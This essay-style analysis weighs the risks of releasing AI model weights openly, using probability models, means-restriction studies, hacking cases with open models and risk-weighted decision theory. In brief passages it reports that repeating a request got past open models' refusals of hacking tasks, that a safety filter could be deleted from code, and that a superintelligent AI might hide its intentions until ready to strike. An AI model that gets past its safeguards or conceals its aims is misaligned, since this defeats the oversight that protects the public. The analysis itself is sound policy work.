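In December 2026, some people were more afraid than the evidence justified. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to upgrade quickly. The British government told the public that it only needed to keep its devices up to date.

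The economist Paul Portney described the general problem in *Trouble in Happyville* (1992). Everyone in an imaginary town believes that a natural substance in the drinking water may cause cancer, and each resident would pay $1,000 to have it removed. The world's best experts are almost certain that the substance is harmless. The town's director of environmental protection must decide whether to order the treatment, which would relieve the residents' real fear but would not improve their health.

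Unfounded fear is still unpleasant, so on the comparative account it can harm people. But the harm comes from a false belief, and the obvious remedy is to tell people the truth, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a useful technology. If fear alone justified restrictions, people could also get almost anything banned by fearing it enough.

A fear can be reasonable even if nothing happens. The conflict-monitoring group ACLED and the campaign group Everytown studied American demonstrations in 2020 and 2021. They found that about 16 per cent of those with armed people present turned violent or destructive, compared with less than 3 per cent of the rest. The guns may not have caused the violence, but someone who stayed away from an armed protest that ended peacefully still had a good reason to, and what she lost by missing it should count in full. If someone overestimates the danger,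 his fear is a reason to inform him first, and it supports a restriction only if he can't be reassured.

### How could anyone measure these costs?

Spending is the easiest to measure, as long as we subtract what organisations would have spent anyway. Share prices are a poor substitute. iTnews reports that shares in the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks rose by more than 13 per cent in early trading after the encryption warning. Investors apparently expected customers to buy more protection, but much of that money moves from one company to another. The rise therefore doesn't measure the loss to society, which is the work the engineers would otherwise have done.

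House prices can show what people would pay to avoid a danger they know about. The economists Leigh Linden and Jonah Rockoff studied a part of North Carolina where anyone could look up the addresses of convicted sex offenders. They found in 2008 that after an offender moved into a neighbourhood, homes within a tenth of a mile of him lost about 4 per cent of their value. That loss reflects both buyers' fear and their estimate of the chance of an attack, so adding it to the expected harm from attacks would count the same danger twice. Surveys that ask people what they would pay to be rid of a dangerous AI model would have the same problem.

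A researcher could estimate the cost of open release by comparing security spending after different kinds of launch. Suppose hospitals spend an extra $30 million after one company announces a powerful model and keeps it private, and an extra $50 million after another publishes the weights of an equally capable model. If nothing else differed, open release would account for the additional $20 million. But if the private model came first, the hospitals would already have bought some of the protection they needed against the published one, so the true figure would be higher. The researcher could instead ask hospitals in advance what they would spend in each case, but their answers would be guesses.

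## How likely is it that a widely available option stays unused?

The hospitals in that comparison would be paying for protection against attacks that might never happen. The likelihood of an attack depends partly on how many people can carry one out, and publishing a model's weights can raise that number from a few dozen to millions.

Suppose that N people hold a dangerous option and that each has a probability p of using it in a given year. Each leaves it unused with probability 1 − p, so if they all decide independently, the probability that nobody uses it is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one person does is therefore

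1 − (1 − p)^N

The table shows the result when p is 1 in 10 million.

| Holders | Chance of at least one use in a year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10 million | 63% | over 99.99% |

Nobody knows the value of p for any grave misuse of AI, so 1 in 10 million is only an illustration. The figure is low, since only about seven people would use the option each year if everyone in Britain held it. Even so, in a group of ten million holders, someone would probably use it within a year. Extra years raise the chance of use just as extra people do, and a developer can't recall published weights, even if nobody misuses them in the first year.

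People also differ in how likely they are to misuse the option. Suppose that 999,990 of a million holders never would, and that the other ten each have a 1 per cent chance of doing so. The chance of at least one use is then 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6 per cent, almost the same as before. All of the danger in this example comes from those ten people, so it remains even if Howard is right that most people are decent.

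The formula assumes that the holders act independently, and they may not. Suppose every would-be attacker relies on the same software flaw, and there is an even chance that engineers repair it first. If they do, p is zero. If they don't, let p be 2 in 10 million, so the average is unchanged. With ten million holders, the chance of at least one attack falls from 63 to 43 per cent. The expected number of attacks is still one a year, because the additional years with none are offset by more years with several. A shared cause like this makes the option more likely to stay unused, but doesn't reduce the average damage.

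Imitation doesn't change the chance of a first attack, but it increases the number of attacks that follow.

### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom thinks that if bombs had been easy to make, people would have destroyed many cities, some out of hatred, some for ransom and some just to see what would happen. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would help destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly for it. They are a tiny fraction of humanity, but they would have access to any technology that everyone can use.

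His reasoning is similar to the calculation above. If a randomly chosen person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to destroy a city, a large enough population will almost certainly contain hundreds who do. He adds that people would be especially likely to think of destroying a city after the first attack.

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. A few holders with a lot to lose can evidently leave an option unused for decades, though they may also have been lucky.

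Bostrom doesn't think every dangerous technology is like easy nukes. The more damage one use does, the fewer people need to be able to carry it out before the danger becomes unacceptable. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a disease able to kill billions, a single group could be enough to destroy civilization.

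A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Open source LLMs may prove Bostrom's vulnerable world*, compares the release of powerful language models to easy nukes. The comparison exaggerates what a model does by itself, because making a pathogen also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. Bostrom's moderately easy cases are a closer match for these models. He considers it an open question whether we will ever invent something that would devastate civilization by default. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is moving towards easy nukes.

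### One willing developer is enough

A developer has to publish an open model before strangers can misuse it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, apply the same formula to decisions of this kind. They assume that each person wants to act only if acting would be good for the world, but estimates its value with some random error. The person with the highest estimate acts, and the result affects everyone else too.

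Suppose that publishing a certain model has a true value of −1, and that developers' errors in estimating this value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer who is neither reckless nor greedy would still wrongly judge publication to be worthwhile about 16 per cent of the time. If four such developers decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is about 50 per cent, and with ten it is 82 per cent.

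Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as a possible example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each kept it secret. Then staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

A careful developer can allow for the unilateralist's curse by requiring a higher estimate of the benefits before publishing, because being the only one willing to publish probably means having overestimated them. The blog post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues on this basis that the curse doesn't affect every kind of decision-maker, which is reassuring only if developers actually reason this way.

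Another post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends people who act without society's consent. It notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice to conform. This is a fair reason not to treat everyone who publishes alone as a threat, but it is less helpful for deciding about an irreversible release.

Real developers read the same research and run similar tests, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Ten developers may therefore be less likely to include an outlier than the model implies. The model also leaves out developers' commercial reasons to publish or withhold.

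### What happens when people lose access to a means?

These arguments show how a small p adds up, but not how much availability affects what people do. The best evidence on that comes from suicide prevention, where governments and armies have restricted access to a means of suicide and researchers have compared deaths before and after.

From the late 1950s, British gas suppliers gradually replaced the poisonous coal gas in people's homes with safer gas. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim et al., 2021) collects the results. In England and Wales, gas suicides fell by 85 per cent between 1962–63 and 1970–71, and total suicides fell by a third. One study found that suicides by other methods rose by 28 per cent, so some people switched methods, but too few to cancel the fall.

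In Scotland, gas suicides fell by 95 per cent between 1962 and 1975, but the overall suicide rate fell by only 10 per cent. Suicides by other methods rose by about three-quarters as much as gas suicides fell, though some of that rise may have had other causes. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* describes the British case as a decline without any compensating increase, but the Scottish figures don't support that.

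Sri Lanka phased out three pesticides between 2008 and 2011 because they accounted for many of the country's suicides. In *Suicide prevention through means restriction*, Knipe, Chang and colleagues (2017) extended the 2001 to 2010 trend in police records and compared it with the suicides recorded afterwards. In 2015 there were 937 fewer pesticide suicides than the trend predicted but only 495 fewer suicides overall, so other methods had offset almost half of the improvement. The overall figure is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 191 to 828. Unemployment was also falling, but Knipe and colleagues think it fell too steadily to explain the sudden drop in suicides. Rice yields rose over the same period, so the bans don't seem to have ruined the harvest.

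The Israeli army stopped soldiers from taking their weapons home at weekends. According to *The Airman's Edge Project*, a paper on suicide prevention in the American air force, firearm suicides then fell by 70 per cent and all suicides by 40 per cent. *The Prevention of Suicide in Older Military Veterans* reports a fall of nearly 50 per cent in the overall suicide rate between 2006 and 2014. Soldiers still had their weapons for the rest of the week, so a modest obstacle may have saved lives. However, the army's prevention programme also included education, guidance and supervision, according to *A military suicide prevention program in the Israeli Defense Force* (Shelef, Laur and colleagues, 2015), so we can't tell how much the weapons rule achieved by itself just by comparing deaths before and after.

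Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, examined 20 systematic reviews covering 179 studies. They concluded that several kinds of restriction work, including pesticide bans and barriers on bridges. But they rated the quality of 12 reviews as critically low, and many reviews relied on the same few studies.

Publishing a new model adds an option instead of removing one, so the most relevant study may be *Suicide epidemics*, which examines three periods when a new method became common in England and Wales or Taiwan. Overall suicide rates generally rose, though by different amounts in different periods and for men and women. At least some people who used the new method would probably not have died by another.

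### Would a determined attacker find another way?

*Controlling Access to Suicide Means* explains that an obstacle can save a life because a suicidal crisis is usually short and someone who survives it often doesn't try again. Knipe and colleagues also say that restriction works especially well for impulsive acts. An intelligence service or a terrorist group may plan for months, so a delay of a few days would achieve very little. We should therefore expect such attackers to switch to other means more often than people in a suicidal crisis do.

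Restricting one option can still reduce harm when attackers switch to another. The substitute may take longer to prepare, which gives the police more time to notice and the attackers more time to quarrel or give up. It may also be less deadly, as when a man who can't make a pathogen attacks people with a knife. How much a restriction achieves also depends on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do.

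Suicide is also much more common than the kind of attack considered here. In 2011, Sri Lanka's suicide rate was 18.3 per 100,000, about 1,800 times the 1 in 10 million used in the table. Researchers can detect a change in something that common within a few years, but not in a kind of attack that happens once in several decades. The suicide studies therefore give us a reason to think availability matters, but no number to put into the formula.

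### Hackers and open models

Hacking is common enough to observe directly, and hackers have used open models. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes attacks that used DeepSeek's model against targets in 14 countries. Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's name for a spying group linked to China, and ARTEX is a program that lets language models carry out parts of an intrusion. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days in October. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group got into nine of them. A human operator chose the targets and stepped in at important decisions.

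ARTEX also illustrates how hard it is to take back something published. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, the developer withdrew the code in October because people were misusing it, but copies continued to circulate. Several groups, including extortionists, had used it since late August.

It is harder to say what open weights contributed. Ding and Anderson explain that hackers like open models because they can run them on their own machines and change the settings. But DeepSeek also offers its models as an online service, and Vapor Panda used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. ARTEX's documentation suggests that ARTEX also works with models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

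CrowdStrike had not seen the group use AI before, and the group's list of targets had grown, which is at least consistent with AI leading to more attacks. *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, reports that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began handing routine tasks to AI. This is some evidence that AI increased the number of attacks, although groups that were already expanding may have been the most eager to adopt it.

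### Can a model make a novice dangerous?

The hackers in these cases already had some skill. Open release would add many more potential attackers if a model could make up for a lack of skill. The probability p in the formula combines the chance that a person tries to misuse the model with the chance that they succeed. So far, researchers have learned more about the chance of success.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial run in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. All participants could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

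The main test was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Of the 77 participants with AI, 4 did (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. Participants with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant in the full group. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

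Too few participants finished to rule out an effect of AI. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. With the actual numbers, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they later pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a slight decrease in the chance of success to a considerable increase.

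As an illustration, if the factor of 1.4 applied to p, the yearly chance of at least one use among a million holders would rise from 9.5 to about 13 per cent. But the trial measured separate tasks in an equipped laboratory, whereas a real attacker would have to find the materials and do everything in sequence. The models also date from mid-2025, and later ones may help novices more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

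### Rare disasters

Even if an option will probably stay unused this year, the expected harm from releasing it can be very large. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 forum post, considers models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Its author guesses that releasing such models with open weights would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if companies kept them private with good safeguards.

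The 100,000 deaths a year are an expected value, and a typical year would have far fewer. The author puts the death toll of COVID-19 at about 30 million and thinks open release would add somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a similar pandemic. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000 from pandemics of that size alone, the increase would have to be about 0.33 points. Even then, the chance of going 20 years without a pandemic caused by the release would be 94 per cent, and people might well conclude that the release had been harmless.

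Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because a few extreme outcomes account for much of the average. According to the post, one notorious attack could also inspire others, as mass shootings have in the United States. Attacks would then cluster, which would make the worst years even worse.

The author stresses that these figures are one person's judgement, and they depend heavily on how many competent terrorists there are. A commenter pointed out that the security writer Bruce Schneier once ran a contest for ways terrorists could do great damage with few resources. People sent in plenty of ideas, yet terrorists hardly ever attempt anything like them, which is good evidence that very few people want to do as much damage as possible. The author agreed that there are few potential bioterrorists, but replied that a small number of slightly competent attempts would be enough to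 justify such low probabilities.

The post nevertheless advises people who worry most about losing control of AI not to campaign against releasing these models. Its author thinks open weights help outside researchers study AI safety and alert the public to the danger, and that these benefits probably outweigh the deaths. So someone can expect a release to kill a great many people and still not oppose it, if they think it reduces a larger risk.

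### Does the case for restriction need harm without use?

If millions of people can use a dangerous model, it is more likely that someone will use it and cause harm. That risk can justify restricting the model, whether or not an unused option can do harm, provided that releasing the model would add to the existing danger and that the benefits don't outweigh the harm.

An option is much more likely to stay unused when only a few people have it. If 50 employees have access to a model that their company withholds from everyone else, and each has a 1 in 10 million chance of misusing it in a given year, the chance that any of them does so that year is about 1 in 200,000. The real chance may be higher, since thieves and foreign governments have a reason to pressure them. Even so, it is realistic to expect that the option to misuse the model will stay unused. Objections that don't depend on use,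 such as the republican objection to unchecked power, then make up a larger share of those that remain, and they apply to the company that kept the model to itself.

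## How does weighing risks against benefits decide whether to release a model?

Developers, governments and researchers mostly judge the release of a dangerous model by comparing what people would gain from it with the harm that misuse would do. Suppose that release brings a benefit B and raises the probability of some serious misuse by Δp, and that the misuse would cause a loss L. The usual rule is to release the model if

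B > Δp × L

The product on the right is the expected loss from misuse. The rule leaves out any harm a model does without being misused.

Δp measures only how much the release raises the chance of an attack. If a hospital already has a 3 per cent chance of a serious attack and the release would raise it to 3.5 per cent, Δp is 0.5 percentage points. A developer who counted the full 3.5 per cent would attribute to the model risk that existed without it. A release can also make attacks more harmful without making them more likely. If the chance stays at 3 per cent but the loss rises from 1,000 to 1,500, the expected loss rises from 30 to 45. Δp is zero, but the marginal risk is 15.

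### Use and misuse

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, describe the choice as a misuse-use trade-off. Restricting a capability prevents some misuse but also some ordinary use, and it can easily prevent more use than misuse. For example, when they were writing, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Anderljung and Hazell would restrict a capability when other measures aren't enough, the potential harm is high and the restriction can be targeted. Other measures may well be enough if the attacker needs more than AI. Someone who designs a poison with a model still has to get the ingredients, many of which governments already control.

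A filter targeted at misuse can prevent much of a model's expected harm while keeping most of its benefit. If a model has a benefit of 100 and an expected loss of 60, releasing it unfiltered gives a net benefit of 40, and withholding it gives 0. A filter that stops 80 per cent of misuse and 5 per cent of ordinary use cuts the loss to 12 and the benefit to 95, for a net benefit of 83. This gain depends on the filter staying on. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, users could disable the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

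Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that open release had so far done more good than harm, but that the risks might soon outweigh the benefits for some highly capable models. Publishing ordinary software helps defenders more than attackers, because people can find its flaws and fix them. But flaws in an AI model take longer to study and are harder to fix, and nobody can make users switch to the fixed version.

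Seger and colleagues also argued that developers could provide many of the benefits of openness with less risk, for example by giving researchers and auditors special access. So a release can pass the usual rule and still not be the best choice. Suppose open release has a benefit of 100 and an expected loss of 60, for a net value of 40. A monitored service with a benefit of 70 and an expected loss of 10 would have a net value of 60, which is better by 20.

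### How much does a release add?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating marginal risk:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
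5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse had not completed all the steps. They then applied the steps to two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws automatically, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. The marginal risk of fake sexual images of real people was considerable in their judgment, because open image generators let non-experts make pictures of a particular person, and many run on a laptop. Two of the group, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, drew the same contrast in Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* (May 2024). They had found very little evidence that open language models helped bad actors more than closed models or ordinary web searches did.

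Kapoor and colleagues expected the risks to change as models and defences improved, and the risks involving software flaws probably have. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 report that the open model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

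The six steps estimate only the marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the steps provide no way to weigh that risk against the benefits of release and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

The estimate also depends on the baseline. A model may add a lot of danger if people otherwise have only web search, but very little if they already have similar open models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI scored about the same. Compared with those open models, gpt-oss-120b added little danger. But the best models in the test came within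 five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so all the models together may have added much more compared with web search alone.

If every developer compares its model only with the latest open one, the danger can grow a lot even though each release adds little. For example, ten releases that each raise the yearly chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points together raise it by one percentage point, yet each developer can truthfully say its own contribution was small.

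*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing an open model with both existing tools and closed models. It reserves the most intensive testing, including outside audits, for open models that exceed the best closed ones. It reports that most evaluations still don't make these comparisons systematically.

### How far behind are open models?

Open models have so far trailed the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that they had been an average of four months behind since January on its index of general ability.

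The gap in hacking ability matters more for the risk to hospitals. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. AISI also tested it on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from November 2025. The network had no active defenders, so these results don't show how the model would do against a well-protected hospital.

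Epoch AI's later figure for the hacking gap, from October, is 6 to 7 months, but it comes from different tests and a newer model, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but found it significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes then tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

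An open model can add danger even if an equally skilled closed model came out only months earlier. A company can monitor its closed model and ban people who misuse it. The open models AISI tested mostly didn't refuse its hacking tasks, and when one did, repeating the request a few times was enough to get past the refusal. Open models are also cheaper to run. One long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with the comparable closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

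The gap also gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them with an open model. Whether a few months is long enough depends on the defender. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open release who points out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

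### A cautious chooser

Even people who agree on every estimate may disagree about whether to release a model. Let withholding it be worth 0. Releasing it brings a certain benefit of 100 and adds a 1 per cent chance of a loss of 6,000. The expected value of release is

100 − 0.01 × 6,000 = +40

so someone who goes by expected value releases it.

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may be more cautious than this. Her theory of risk-weighted expected utility starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds the gain from each step up to a better outcome, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. The function r represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is the expected value. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024) uses r(p) = p² as an example of a cautious attitude, because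 it gives improvements less weight and so gives the worst outcome more.

The worst outcome in our example is −5,900, because people get the benefit of 100 and suffer the loss of 6,000. The chance of avoiding the loss is 0.99, so the value of release is

−5,900 + 0.99² × 6,000 = −5,900 + 0.9801 × 6,000 = −19.4

and the cautious chooser withholds the model.

With this r, she treats a 1 per cent chance of disaster almost as if it were 2 per cent (1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199). She would release the model only if the added chance of disaster were below 0.84 per cent, whereas someone who goes by expected value would accept anything below 1.67 per cent. They disagree only when the added chance is between these two figures. Nobody can estimate the chance of a grave attack to within a factor of two, so uncertainty about Δp will usually matter more than the attitude to risk.

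Squaring p gives the worse half of the outcomes three times as much weight as the better half. Buchak suggests that a ratio of up to about five to one is reasonable. Raising p to the power 2.58 reflects this more cautious attitude, and it lowers the value of release to about −54.

Expected value is also harder to trust when the probability is tiny and the loss is enormous. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) considers the danger that an AI system itself kills everyone. A one in a million chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström thinks this figure deserves very serious weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because theorists still disagree about multiplying very small probabilities by very large losses.

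### Adding harms that occur without an attack

The sum still leaves out what people pay because a dangerous capability exists, such as the cost of precautions. Call the part of this that the release adds H, and assume that people are certain to bear it. The expected value becomes

100 − H − 60

These harms change the decision once H exceeds 40. With H = 30 the result is +10, so the developer should still release the model, but with H = 50 the result is −10.

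We don't multiply H by the probability of an attack, because people bear it whether or not an attack comes. If an attack were impossible but people still bore an H of 50, the value of release would fall from 100 to 50. H would then have to exceed 100 to justify withholding the model by itself. Caution doesn't change how much H counts, because H is the same in every outcome. An H of 30 lowers the cautious chooser's result by 30, from −19.4 to −49.4.

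Objections to unchecked power are harder to include in H. If a power wrongs people without harming them, as some republican political theorists may think, it isn't clear what number to subtract for that wrong.

An analyst can easily count the same danger twice here. Suppose the 30 pays for defences that cut the added chance of an attack from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The expected loss then falls from 60 to 24, and release is worth 100 − 30 − 24 = 46. If she subtracted the cost of the defences but still used the 1 per cent chance, she would get 100 − 30 − 60 = 10, which ignores the protection the defences give.

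Counting pure risk as a harm can lead to a similar mistake. If we treat being at risk as a harm equal to the expected loss, we subtract another 60, and the value of release falls from +40 to −20. The decision changes even though we have learned nothing about the attack or the damage it would do. Finkelstein could defend the extra 60, since she thinks being at risk is itself a harm. But if Bowen is right that people dislike risk only because they want to avoid the injury, the expected loss already covers what they object to.

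The −20 is close to the cautious chooser's −19.4 because r(p) = p² and the extra harm each roughly double the weight of the danger. Someone who applies both gets −79.4 and may have counted the same dislike of risk twice.

### Whose caution should count?

A person deciding only for herself can use her own attitude to risk, but a developer that publishes a model decides for millions of other people, some of whom are more cautious than its managers.

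Buchak thinks that when we choose for someone else, we should use that person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. Mogensen's 2022 working paper of the same title recounts her example of an acquaintance who has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm completely but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave milder pain in either case. Buchak says we should apply ice, unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. By the same reasoning, a developer that doesn't know how much risk people would accept should withhold the model in our example.

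However, letting the most cautious person decide for a whole population would block almost everything. In M-Phi's *What we together risk*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew imagines five million people who must choose between coal and nuclear power. They agree about how likely an accident is and how bad it would be, but half a million of them are more cautious and prefer coal. Pettigrew thinks it would still be acceptable to build the nuclear plants. But when he and a friend were climbing a mountain in worsening weather, he thought the more cautious of the two should decide. He admits he has no theory to explain why the more cautious of two people should have a veto when a small minority of a population should not.

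He later proposed averaging everyone's attitudes, with extra weight for cautious people. Suppose nine people in ten go by expected value and the tenth uses r(p) = p². If each cautious person counts three times as much as anyone else, cautious people have a quarter of the total weight, and release is worth about +25. They would need about two-thirds of the weight to block release.

Mogensen objects that this method can go against everybody's wishes. In his example, two people each have a wellbeing of 5, and we can flip a coin that will give one of them 11 and the other 0. The flip is certain to raise the total from 10 to 11, so anyone who looks only at the total will flip the coin, whatever their attitude to risk. But if both people use r(p) = p², each values the flip at 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 and would rather keep 5. Mogensen doubts that we can respect people's attitudes to risk by choosing something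 they would both refuse.

The same problem arises if a release leads to many small attacks instead of one disaster. Suppose publishing a model would certainly cause an attack on exactly one of 100 hospitals, which would lose 60, and would bring other people a benefit of 100. The total is +40 whichever hospital is attacked, so a cautious chooser has no gamble to avoid. But each hospital has a 1 per cent chance of losing 60. With r(p) = p², that is as bad for the hospital as a certain loss of 1.194, which adds up to 119.4 for all 100 hospitals. If we value each hospital's gamble separately and subtract the sum of these losses from the benefit, the release is worth 100 − 119.4 = −19.4.

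Pettigrew replied that a developer has to justify to the people affected only its attitude to risk, not its final choice. Once it has fairly combined their attitudes, it can maximise total welfare. Mogensen finds this unconvincing. The person who flips the coin can say that he used the attitude both people share, but he would have flipped it whatever their attitude was. Mogensen accepts that valuing each person's gamble separately sometimes means rejecting an option that is certain to produce a better total, so people who care only about outcomes can't accept this approach.

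In the hospital example, the people in danger have a chance of losing 60 and no chance of gaining anything, so they would object to the release even if they went by expected value. Under the usual rule, a gain to a programmer can still make up for a loss to a patient in another country. Häggström compares the bosses of AI companies with a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver, however, asks the passengers first, and they would also save the five minutes.

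Häggström accepts that a company can't ask every person on Earth for consent, because giving everyone a veto would stop technological progress. He wants the public to decide through elections in which AI risks are a central issue. A developer could also pay for the hospitals' defences, which would give some of the benefit to the people who bear the danger.

### A choice that nobody can undo

Withholding a model leaves the developer free to publish it later, but publishing the weights is permanent. This freedom is worth something if the developer might learn more in the meantime. Suppose that the 1 per cent chance of disaster is really an average. There is a one in ten chance that the model is dangerous, in which case release adds a 10 per cent chance of the 6,000 loss, and otherwise release adds no danger. Publishing now is still worth +40. Suppose also that waiting six months would reduce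 the benefit from 100 to 90 but would reveal whether the model is dangerous. The developer would publish it only if it was safe, so waiting is worth

0.9 × 90 = 81

which is about twice as much as publishing now. A model can therefore pass the usual rule today and still be worth holding back. But if the developer would learn nothing in those six months, waiting is worth only 90 − 60 = 30, and it should publish now.

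*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends this kind of delay. Developers should first offer a model through a controlled service, and publish the weights only if no substantial harm emerges over a long enough period and they are confident that they can manage the risks. However, six months without substantial harm are weak evidence by themselves, because the service's safeguards may have prevented it. As Seger and colleagues point out, a model that behaves safely under restricted access may not be safe once people can retrain it. The developer would learn more by removing the safeguards itself and testing what the model can then do.

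Withholding a model doesn't always preserve the option to decide later, because a rival may publish an equally capable one or the weights may leak. Patients who needed a useful model during the delay also can't recover the time they lost.

The risks of permanent releases also add up. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2 per cent chance of human extinction from continued AI development, because AI might save us from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying a figure like this to each new model separately. At 2 per cent each, 35 releases would make extinction more likely than not.

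### Waiting for a small disaster

Scott Alexander recommends a different kind of waiting in an August 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten. He thinks open weights probably won't be sustainable in the long run, but he would not campaign for a ban yet. In his view, the public hates to prepare for disasters and overreacts once they happen, as it did with the September 11 attacks and COVID-19. He therefore argues that asking for restrictions in advance uses up a lot of political influence and usually fails, so people should do it only when waiting for the first "foreshock", or small early disaster, would be too late.

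By this test, he would act early against a takeover by a superintelligent AI, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready to strike. He would wait on hacking, because although criminals might do billions of dollars of damage with open models, governments would step in long before the internet collapsed. He would also wait on bioterrorism. The median attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one, and AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An anthrax attack might then kill two people instead of one, and he expects governments to panic and ban everything in response.

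Alexander concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between those two points. If the chance of an attempt is 20 per cent each year and the interval lasts two years, the chance of no warning is 64 per cent. But he argues that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. If it raised the yearly chance of an attempt to 60 per cent, the chance of no warning would fall to 16 per cent, which is still high when the next attack could kill millions. Most attempts have killed nobody, and another like that may not alarm anyone.

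He adds that hacking alone would probably get people's attention. That may lead to a ban, but a ban can't recall the models people have already downloaded. An attacker who needs a year to prepare will probably use a model that is a year old. By the time of the attack, developers may have published several better ones, which will remain available to the next attacker. Waiting for a foreshock works only if the models in circulation by then are too weak to cause the main disaster.

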